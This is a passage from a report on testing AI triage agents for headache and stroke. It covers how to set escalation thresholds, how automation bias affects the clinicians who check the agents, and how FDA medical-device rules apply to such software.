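| Cause | Haemorrhage, a brief stroke-like attack, giant cell arteritis, migraine | The agent misses emergencies, or sends everyone to hospital |

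Changing the simulated patient's sex should leave the agent's advice the same in most versions. Changing the age or onset time may change the correct advice, so clinicians have to decide what is correct for each version separately.

The agent must be able to ask questions, and the simulated patient should reveal a fact only when the agent asks for it or when a real patient would volunteer it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance and call this kind of test the most important missing experiment in the field. Fixed answers make runs comparable, but they can't cover an unexpected question. A language model working from the fact sheet, as in Auger and Scott's design, can reply to any question. It may make up a symptom, though, so somebody should check a sample of its replies against the sheet.

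Before seeing any of the agent's output, more than one clinician should independently decide the right action, based on what the agent could have known at that point as well as the true diagnosis. Fraile Navarro and colleagues rechecked a sample of 15 disputed answers, and their physician's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. Cases on which the clinicians cannot agree should go in a separate group and not count as errors, whatever the agent chose. Giving some of the same conversations to emergency nurses and doctors would show whether a failure is specific to the agent.

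The score for each conversation should record:

- where the agent told the patient to go and how soon, including any condition attached to the advice
- how many questions it asked before giving urgent advice
- which essential facts it never asked about
- which tests and drugs it recommended or discouraged
- whether the true cause was on its list of diagnoses

The scorer should judge conditional advice by what would happen to a patient who followed it exactly, with the equipment and knowledge that patient has. For example, "Go now if your neck is stiff" fails if the patient has a haemorrhage without a stiff neck.

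An agent's stated confidence cannot replace these scores. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

The number of emergencies in a test limits what a good result can prove. If an agent makes no unsafe decisions in n independent cases, its true rate of unsafe decisions could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Auger and Scott had 42 emergencies at each level of completeness, so even after a perfect score, a rate of up to about 7% would still be possible. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 emergencies without a single failure. A developer who wants to make that claim about a particular group, such as women under 50, needs about 300 emergencies from that group. Sixteen variants of one asthma attack do not count as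 16 independent cases. Testers still need to run each case several times, because an agent that sends the same patient to hospital in only four runs out of five will miss some emergencies.

The developer should test the finished product, including its instructions, record access and screen text, and not just the underlying model. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added instructions to reason like a frontline clinician, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest in their study. A small change to an agent's instructions can therefore plausibly make it better or worse, so the developer must rerun the whole test whenever the model or its instructions change. The developer should also keep some cases private, as Auger and Scott do with their transcripts, because a model trained on them could pass by reproducing memorized answers.

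## Deciding when the agent must escalate and how a clinician checks it

Testing can show how many emergencies an agent misses and how many patients with harmless headaches it sends to hospital, but someone has to decide how many of each to accept. That decision determines when the agent must escalate, either by directing the patient to more urgent care or by handing the case to a clinician. If nobody decides, the agent will apply whatever balance its training produced.

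### Setting the threshold

Suppose that missing an emergency is k times as bad as a needless referral, and that a patient has a probability p of having an emergency. Sending her home has an expected cost of p × k, because the harm occurs only if she is ill. Referring her has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the referral is needless only if she is well. Referral is the better choice when p × k is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as

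p > 1 ÷ (1 + k).

If missing a condition is 99 times as bad as a needless referral, the agent should refer every patient whose probability of having the condition is above 1%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%.

Take 1,000 headache patients, of whom 71 have a serious cause, as in the HEAD study. Suppose the agent's probabilities are accurate and sort the patients into four groups (the groups are invented for illustration):

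| Agent's probability | Patients | With a serious cause | Threshold 1% (k = 99) | Threshold 9% (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 2 | Clears | Clears |
| 3% | 300 | 9 | Refers | Clears |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | Refers | Refers |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | Refers | Refers |

If every referral leads to a scan, the 1% threshold results in 600 scans and two missed patients, compared with 300 scans and 11 missed patients at the 9% threshold. At the lower threshold, doctors would find nine more people with a serious cause and scan 291 more people without one, or about 32 for each extra person found. Doctors in the HEAD study scanned 36.6% of patients, so a department using the 1% threshold would need roughly two-thirds more scans than they ordered.

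Few clinicians would state a value for k, but one can be calculated from the risks they say they would accept. In the survey mentioned earlier, emergency consultants would accept a 2.8% risk of haemorrhage after testing and specialists 1.1%, which correspond to k values of about 35 and 90. These values concern one disease and patients who have already had tests, so they are only a starting point for an agent that advises people at home.

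The right k also depends on the hospital. A needless referral does more harm when patients are queuing for the scanner, because it may delay a scan for someone who is ill. A hospital should decide beforehand whether the threshold may rise on a busy night, and who may raise it.

### The thresholds models use by default

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, worked out the k that models apply when nobody specifies one. They reused 1,248 variants of the written cases from the ChatGPT Health test, including its textbook emergencies. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should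 go to the emergency department now, yes or no. If a model refers most patients to whom it gives a probability above 20%, and few of those below, it behaves as if k were 4.

The defaults all favoured safety, but how strongly varied with the model and how much reasoning it did. A supplier's update could therefore unintentionally change how many patients an agent refers.

The researchers then told the models, in plain language, how many times worse a missed emergency was than a needless visit, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Most models shifted in the right direction. At a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50% more of the clear emergencies without making more needless referrals. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely shifted when reasoning was off. The Claude models shifted less than instructed, especially at extreme ratios such as 100:1. A hospital that wants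 a k of 99 for headache would be at that extreme, so it should measure what the agent does rather than rely on the instruction.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an unstated preference against referral rather than poor medical knowledge. The models rated a random clear emergency as more likely to need urgent care than a random non-emergency 95 to 99% of the time. But ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, so this preference explains only part of the under-triage. The researchers also had to use GPT-5-mini as a stand-in because the version of ChatGPT Health in the original test is no longer available.

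The ranking result is weak evidence about headache, because the clear emergencies were the same few asthma and diabetes cases as in the original test. When Yamin and colleagues also counted the textbook and borderline cases as emergencies, the figure fell to 88–94%.

The formula works only if patients given a 1% probability of illness are ill about 1% of the time, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. If the patients an agent rates at 8% are ill 1% of the time, a hospital that wants a 1% threshold should set the cut-off at 8%. Yamin and colleagues suggest finding this cut-off from a modest sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. Such a sample may be too small for subarachnoid haemorrhage. At a prevalence of 1%, 500 headache patients would include about five haemorrhages, so one unusual case could move the cut-off a long way.

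Once the hospital has set a cut-off, it can put the ratio in the agent's instructions or have ordinary program code compare the agent's probability with the cut-off. The code is easier to check because it applies the cut-off the same way every time, which the model may not do.

### Seven specialist agents for headache

An overall probability does not tell a doctor which warning sign lies behind it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, built a system that looks for each sign separately. It is meant for family doctors, and "secondary" means that another condition causes the headache. From ten North American guidelines the researchers drew seven red flags:

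- thunderclap onset
- signs of irritation around the brain, such as a stiff neck
- swelling of the optic nerve
- signs of giant cell arteritis
- signs of illness elsewhere in the body
- a focal neurological deficit
- a first or worst-ever headache from the age of 40

A language model acting as a router reads the written case and lists the specialist agents to call, with a short reason and quotations from the notes. Each specialist is also a language model that answers yes or no about one red flag and explains why. The specialists run at the same time. Ordinary program code then checks whether every listed agent ran and calls any that did not. Finally, the system combines the answers and logs each step.

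Wu and colleagues added the check because small models sometimes listed an agent and then failed to call it. The check appears to cover only agents that the router listed, so it would not help if the router missed a red flag. Because there are only seven specialist agents, a hospital could avoid that risk by running all of them on every patient.

The researchers compared the system with a single model that looked for all seven flags at once. They tested each with a short question ("Does this patient have...?") and with definitions drawn from the guidelines. The scores below are F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of raised flags that were right) and recall (the share of true flags found).

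| Model | Single model, short question | Single model, guideline text | Seven agents, short question | Seven agents, guideline text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

Seven agents with guideline text scored highest for four of the five models, but for Llama they scored slightly lower than the simplest arrangement. Giving guideline text to a single agent lowered the score for every model, and splitting the work among agents without guideline text helped only Qwen-30b.

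For safety, recall matters more than F1. The seven agents with guideline text had a higher F1 than the single Qwen-30b model with the short question because they raised fewer wrong flags, but their recall was slightly lower (79.6% compared with 80.6%). Even the best arrangement therefore missed about a fifth of the red flags in an average case. A patient with two flags may still reach a doctor if the system finds only one, but Wu and colleagues consider the results too weak for clinical use. They used small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and today's strongest models would probably score higher.

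All 90 test cases had a secondary headache, so the study could not measure false alarms in people with migraine or tension headache, who would make up most of the patients. Only eight cases had signs of giant cell arteritis and four had a focal deficit. The cases came mainly from published reports, and some included test results that are not available at a first visit. For example, one case in Wu and colleagues' paper included spinal fluid tests that had already confirmed a fungal infection.

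The thunderclap agent also defined a thunderclap headache as one that peaks within an hour, whereas the usual limit is one minute. The broader definition has some merit for screening, since a few haemorrhages cause headaches that take more than ten minutes to peak. But a doctor who reads "thunderclap: yes" will probably assume the pain peaked almost at once, when the patient may have had a migraine that built up over 40 minutes. The agent should show the time to peak in minutes beside the label.

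### A probability for every option

Decision2Care, which Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, makes decisions without writing text. Its decision model, like those Bontrup tested on triage, gives a probability to every option on a fixed list. Program code then carries out the most probable action, and orders a test if the probability that the test is needed reaches 0.5. The system logs each question, the information available at that moment and all the probabilities. A reviewer can remove one result, rerun the decision and see whether the answer changes.

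The 0.5 cut-off applies to the probability that the patient should have the test, not the probability that she is ill. The first probability already includes some assumption about acceptable risk before the code acts, so a cut-off of 0.5 does not imply that a missed test and a wasted one are equally bad (k = 1). A hospital that wants to set k itself would need to ask the model for the probability of disease and apply its own cut-off.

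On 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, Decision2Care named the right diagnosis 86.5% of the time, in a median of 2.2 seconds. A text-based agent was right between 86.1 and 91.7% of the time, depending on the language model behind it, and took more than 90 seconds. Only seven patients had a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Decision2Care diagnosed three of them correctly, and the text-based agent did no better on average. Every patient had one of 12 diseases and was ill enough to be admitted, so this study did not measure false alarms in harmless headache either.

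The system escalates to a clinician when its confidence in the diagnosis is below 0.70. It did not escalate 269 of the 546 cases, and it got 265 of those right. The cases it sent for review included 67 of its 71 errors. In each of the other four errors, a single imaging report had raised its confidence above the cut-off. In one, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the agent gave that diagnosis although the patient had pancreatitis. An agent could make the same kind of mistake with a normal report from a head CT done 30 hours after a headache began.

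When Bao and colleagues withheld the history, Decision2Care became more cautious. It kept 35.1% of cases, down from 49.7%, and was still right in 97.5% of them. Auger and Scott saw the reverse in their headache transcripts, where less history led to less urgent advice. Misleading results were more dangerous than missing ones, because when the researchers replaced the decisive findings with normal ones, the agent kept only 4.2% of cases but was wrong in about one in six of them. Bao and colleagues did not check whether the confidence scores were calibrated, and they say that each hospital would have to set and validate its own cut-off.

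### Fixed rules

A developer can also write rules in program code that the model cannot override. For example, if the agent has no onset time, the code blocks any advice to stay at home and passes the patient to a clinician.

Such a rule addresses the known problem of unsafe triage when histories are incomplete. It also works the same way however the patient speaks, whereas *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models can change their advice in response to clinically irrelevant wording. A doctor can read a handful of rules in a minute, and a developer can test them in every combination, but no one can test a language model exhaustively.

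But rules cover only the cases their writers anticipated. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared the NHS 111 Online symptom checker, which follows fixed rules, with ChatGPT and Gemini. The checker sent four of five emergencies to hospital but offered the fifth patient, who had acute angle-closure glaucoma, a call with a nurse. Both language models recognised this condition, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause headache and blindness, as an emergency. However, both models rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was, while the checker classified every non-emergency correctly. The comparison illustrates the errors each approach can make, but it included too few cases to show how common they are.

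A rule that requires an onset time also checks only that a time was entered, so it can miss a wrong one. VOICE, the stroke system described earlier, once recorded the time of onset as the time the patient was last known well, and a simple rule would have accepted that entry. A rule that demands a clock time can also cause needless referrals. Someone whose headache came on gradually about three weeks ago cannot give a clock time, so the rule should accept "about three weeks ago" as an answer.

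The best arrangement is probably to let rules raise the level of urgency but never lower it. The model can still escalate a patient whom no rule covers, such as the one with glaucoma, but it can't override the rule for a missing onset time. This leads to more over-triage, because either the rules or the model can trigger a referral. In the example of 1,000 patients, if one in ten of the 400 people cleared at the 1% threshold had no usable onset time, the rule would add 40 referrals. Each further rule would add more, so the list should be short.

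### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch the remaining errors, but people who see wrong advice often follow it. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the supposed AI was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment was designed to win the radiologists' trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

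Training clinicians in AI does not seem to stop wrong suggestions from misleading them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to ChatGPT suggestions that were either free of errors or contained serious, deliberate errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% did so. The group assigned the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

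The effect of wrong suggestions is easy to overstate, because doctors also make the same mistakes unaided. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but the software may have failed on the harder cases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, accounted for this by also running the assistant in the background for doctors who could not see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they could not. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

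If those rates applied to the 11 patients missed at the 9% threshold, doctors who saw the agent's advice would repeat the error in about six of them and catch it in the other five. Without the advice, they would miss only about four. Overall, though, the same assistant raised the share of cases in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was right from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

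The total harm depends on how often the software is wrong and how often people follow it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, harm resulted because pathologists adopted the AI's error. That is 10% of the wrong predictions and 0.2% of all observations.

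The form of the advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gave its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw a single answer and 30.4% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning also raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, while the other two formats did not significantly improve it.

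This is surprising, because doctors use ranked lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list and in four with the reasoning, so the radiologists did not face the same errors in both formats. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. A hospital should test its own display rather than assume that one format is safe.

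None of these trials took place in a working emergency department or focused on headache or stroke. Tired staff with a full waiting room might well check less carefully than volunteers in a study.

### Making the check worth its time

Hiding the agent's advice until a clinician has recorded her own judgement can keep that judgement independent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the AI's view of a written case either before or after giving theirs. Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. Their answers before any AI help averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the group that answered first. The trial could not show whether recording a judgement first protects against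 bad advice, because the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors.

Having clinicians commit to an answer first does not fully protect them from adopting the AI's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer before they saw the AI's answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But of the 48 times a physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to the wrong answer 17 times.

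Physicians who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds excluding those who did not follow the instructions. That adds up to about 16 to 26 hours of doctors' time per 1,000 patients. Answering first adds much less time at triage, because the nurse has to enter an urgency level anyway and the software only has to wait until she has done so. It is a weaker check when the agent took the history, because the doctor's own view then depends on the questions the agent asked.

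To get an independent second opinion, a department should also give the agent the facts of the case without the doctor's opinion. When physicians pasted in their own answers with the case, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. This happened even though the developers had instructed the AI to analyse the case first.

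Showing sources helps doctors accept good advice but can also make bad advice more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were wrong adopted the AI's correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34.0% if not. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases without a supporting citation but in only 8 of 23 with one. These numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to spot. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

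For headache, the most useful source for the agent to show is probably the patient's own words. A genuine guideline on early scans appears to support discharge even when the scan was done too late for the guideline to apply. A line such as "started around nine, husband not sure" lets the doctor judge the onset time herself and takes seconds to read. The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' trial averaged 189 words, about 126 more than the plain answers, which adds roughly half a minute of reading per patient.

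A list of missing facts shows the doctor what to ask next, which a recommendation alone may not. Cusacovich and colleagues tested an assistant that showed suggested diagnoses and prompts for further questions and examinations during the consultation. Consultations took 10.7% longer with it, so a doctor who normally sees 20 patients in a shift would see about 18. The trial did not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the suggestions. A list limited to facts that would change the decision, such as "onset time unknown" or "nobody has asked about jaw pain", should add less time, and staff are more likely to keep reading it.

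A second human reader is the most labour-intensive check, and none of these trials tested one. The extra reader may also catch fewer errors than hoped. Bao and colleagues asked three intensive-care clinicians to predict deaths in 72 cases, chosen to include many that Decision2Care got wrong. In 20 of the 33 cases where its prediction of death within 90 days was wrong, at least two of the clinicians were wrong too. The clinicians took a median of 3.4 minutes per prediction. At that pace, a second reader would need about 23 hours to review the 400 patients cleared at the 1% threshold, looking for two with a serious cause, and few people could stay alert throughout.

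A crowded department would do better to reserve the second reader for patients who are about to go home even though an essential fact is missing or the agent and the first clinician disagree. The second reader should see the history and results but not the agent's recommendation. If the first clinician overrides the agent, a brief note in the record explaining why will help the next doctor and may matter if a jury has to judge the decision.

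## Whether the software is a medical device in the United States

A hospital's choices about when an agent escalates and what a clinician sees also affect whether the agent is a medical device under American law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and makers of the riskier ones generally need its permission before selling them. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless Congress has exempted it.

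The first thing to establish is therefore the maker's intended use, which a disclaimer alone does not determine. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's labelling, marketing claims and functions can all bring it under FDA oversight. The FDA also assesses each function separately, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions.

Suppose a company sells a headache and stroke agent in four versions. The diagnosis list shows an emergency doctor the possible causes of a patient's symptoms, with sources. The stroke-team alert tells staff to activate the stroke team. The CT reader analyses the patient's CT images. The patient app tells people at home where to seek care and how soon.

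### The four criteria for exemption

Congress created the exemption in 2016, in what is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The software must meet all four criteria:

1. Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines and studies.
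3. Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Independent review: it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software when making a decision about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. It classes a radiologist's written report as medical information and the scan itself as an image. A single blood pressure reading is also information, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings form a pattern. Any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose counts as a medical image, so StrokeGuard, which analyses phone video of a patient's face and arms, would fail the inputs criterion. An agent that listens for slurred speech would probably fail too, because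 the FDA treats software that diagnoses illness from recorded speech as analysing a signal. An agent that only transcribes the caller's words has a better case for exemption.

A health care professional is someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to give care. This definition covers triage nurses and presumably paramedics, but perhaps not every 911 call-taker. Patients and their relatives are not included, so software that advises them falls outside this exemption.

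The independent-review criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker tell the professional which inputs the software needs, how the maker developed and validated it, and what data it relies on. The output should also point out missing information, such as an unknown onset time. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because the doctor cannot see how the test cases were spread across hospitals and ethnic groups. In another, software that ranks depression treatments is a device partly because the doctor cannot open the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

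A company that rents its language model from a supplier may not know what data the supplier trained it on. The FDA accepts other ways of meeting the criterion, so the company could rely on named guidelines and on tests of the finished product, though it is unclear whether these would satisfy the agency. Meeting the criterion does not make the advice safe, because citations can make wrong advice more persuasive, as in the dermatology experiment described earlier.

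### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the exemption narrowly. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) reported that the guidance excluded software that supports time-critical decisions from the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute. The agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental.

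The FDA still holds that software fails the recommendations criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction, but can meet it by giving a list of options. However, the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules ("enforcement discretion") against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy.

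The FDA gives the example of software that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. This software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The 58-year-old woman with a sudden headache and a heavy arm may have had either a haemorrhage or a brief stroke-like attack, so an agent that gave only one of these diagnoses would not qualify for the FDA's leniency, even if her case were not urgent.

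### Whether software for urgent decisions can be exempt

The FDA also deleted the mention of time-critical decisions from its explanation of the recommendations criterion. Its correction of 29 January removed two references it had left in by mistake. On its own, the deletion seems to make emergency software eligible for the exemption.

The rest of the guidance largely removes that possibility. Under the independent-review criterion, the FDA still excludes software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision", because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice. Software has to meet all four criteria, so removing this exclusion from one does not help if it remains in another. Enforcement discretion does not help either, because it covers only software that meets every other requirement.

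The FDA's examples point the same way. The guidance lists three kinds of stroke software as devices even though all of them can work from written information alone:

- software that searches a patient's medical information for signs of a life-threatening condition, such as stroke, and alerts a professional
- software that uses a radiologist's score or report of a head CT to identify whether to start a particular drug
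- software that uses the radiologist's findings and admission information to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre

For all three, the FDA cites both the recommendations criterion and the independent-review criterion, and mentions time-critical decisions. Other examples distinguish urgent from non-urgent use. The FDA may exercise enforcement discretion for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke, but not for software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It may also do so for software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but not for software that recommends one for acute back pain after an injury.

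A developer can still argue that the FDA has misread the law. The statute has no time limit, and the guidance is not binding. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The FDA also relies on the claim that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, for which it cites a single engineering conference paper from 2004. The claim is plausible, but a developer could test it by measuring whether emergency doctors have time to check the agent's reasons. The guidance suggests such usability tests for some products. But few companies would want to launch a product relying on this argument, because if they lost, they would have sold an unauthorised device.

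The exemption is more likely to cover software that supports decisions a doctor makes over several hours. Suppose a patient's CT is normal and the doctor has to choose between a lumbar puncture later that night and a scan of the arteries. If the software sets out the case for each test and shows the guideline alongside, the doctor has time to disagree with it. The FDA has published no example like this, so a developer should ask the agency before relying on the exemption.

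### Classifying the four versions

| Version | Closest example in the FDA guidance | Criteria it fails | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis list | Possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results | Independent review, if the maker intends it for emergencies | Probably a device in an emergency department; probably exempt in a headache clinic |
| Stroke-team alert | Alarm for stroke or sepsis | Recommendations; independent review | Device |
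| CT reader | Image analysis that tells a blocked vessel from a bleed | Inputs; information; recommendations | Device |
| Patient app | Insulin calculator for a patient with diabetes | Recommendations, because the user is not a professional | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules |

The diagnosis list is the hardest function to classify. The case for exemption is that the guidance does not limit its diagnosis example to clinics, and that it also gives an example of exempt software that offers test and treatment options for adults who arrive with symptoms of pneumonia. But a company that markets the list for thunderclap headache or suspected stroke is describing a time-sensitive task. Marketing it as a general aid for any complaint would strengthen the company's case, though perhaps not if its sales staff promise faster stroke diagnosis. The government can also withdraw the exemption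 from a particular function by formal order, after public comment, if the function is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

The patient app's legal status is clear, but how the FDA would treat it in practice is less so. The FDA's separate policy on mobile medical apps, to which the guidance refers, has for years listed symptom checkers among the devices for which the agency does not intend to enforce its requirements. These include software that takes a user through a questionnaire and recommends a type of health care facility. The policy predates agents that choose their own questions and read a patient's record. A developer could claim that its agent is a kind of questionnaire, but an agent that might tell someone with a haemorrhage to go to bed poses a greater risk than the policy seems intended to cover.

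### How stroke-flagging software reached the market

A developer whose product is a device usually seeks permission to market it through one of two routes. In a 510(k) submission, the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. If there is no predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the developer can make a De Novo request. When the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category of device with its own requirements, and later products can use the first device in that category as their predicate. The riskiest devices need a fuller review called premarket approval.

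In February 2018, the FDA granted Viz.ai's De Novo request for ContaCT, the first software of this kind for stroke. ContaCT looked for a blocked large artery on a CT angiogram and sent an alert to a specialist's phone. Viz.ai submitted a retrospective study of 300 scans, in which the software's sensitivity was about 88% and its specificity about 90%, judged against trained neuroradiologists. Viz.ai also found that the software alerted the specialist after about 7 minutes on average, compared with about 59 minutes in usual care. The company did not have to show that patients recovered better.

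The FDA accepted this evidence because the agency restricted what the software could do. Software in this category sends a notification, but does not mark a spot on the original image or remove any scan from the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan as usual, and the specialist must not diagnose from the preview on the phone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a blocked large artery. At the accuracy in the study, the software would flag 88 of them, miss 12 and raise 90 false alarms. The radiologist should still find the 12, although later than if the software had flagged them. If a hospital treated the absence of an alert as a normal result, those patients could lose their chance of treatment.

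Aidoc, RapidAI and other companies later obtained 510(k) clearances for similar software that flags bleeding or blocked arteries. In April 2022 the FDA reminded health care providers by letter that software for flagging blocked large arteries is not meant for diagnosis, because it was concerned that some were not using the software as intended. How well the restrictions work therefore depends partly on how hospitals use the software.

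The CT reader could follow this route if it only flagged scans. If it diagnosed a stroke or ruled one out, it would need a different predicate or a De Novo request, and probably stronger evidence. The stroke-team alert does not fit the category because it works from the patient's history and record rather than images. Its developer could still propose similar restrictions, allowing the alert to speed up a patient's care but never to delay it or replace the clinician's usual assessment.

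There is little precedent for clearing language models as medical devices. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc's 510(k) clearance in December 2025. The two accounts can both be true if UpDoc was not yet on sale. UpDoc is a narrow product used under a clinician's supervision, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the medical content. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, advises them to define a similarly narrow use.

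That design suits some parts of emergency headache diagnosis. A language model could ask about the onset time in ordinary words, and program code could apply fixed rules, such as what to do when the onset time is missing. FDA permission would be harder to get for an agent that also decides which diagnoses to consider, because the FDA could not check the agent's reasoning the way it can check a protocol.

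### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets out ideas for regulating such agents. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether its existing legal powers cover the ideas. A developer cannot rely on the paper, but can use it to see what the agency may ask for.

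The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence are giving non-directive information, giving information that directs someone to act, taking action under a professional's supervision, and full autonomy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this approach to the standard method of weighing the probability of harm against its severity.

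Innolitics describes several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information. Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug without a clinician is riskier than prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive.

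The four versions might fall on the axes as follows:

| Version | How independently it acts | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis list | Mostly non-directive; more directive if it puts one diagnosis far above the rest | Severe if the doctor never considers the missing diagnosis |
| Stroke-team alert | Directs action; takes action if it pages the team itself | Severe for a missed stroke; usually milder for a false alarm |
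| CT reader | Non-directive if it reports a finding; directs action if it recommends treatment | Severe, since a missed bleed could lead to a clot-dissolving drug |
| Patient app | Directs action | Severe, and no professional checks the advice |

All four versions have potentially severe consequences, because a missed haemorrhage or stroke can kill. They therefore differ mainly in how independently they act. A developer can reduce that independence by, for example, having a nurse confirm each page to the stroke team. An agent can also become more directive during a conversation. It might begin by explaining migraine and end by telling the patient that she can wait until morning, so the FDA would assess realistic whole conversations.

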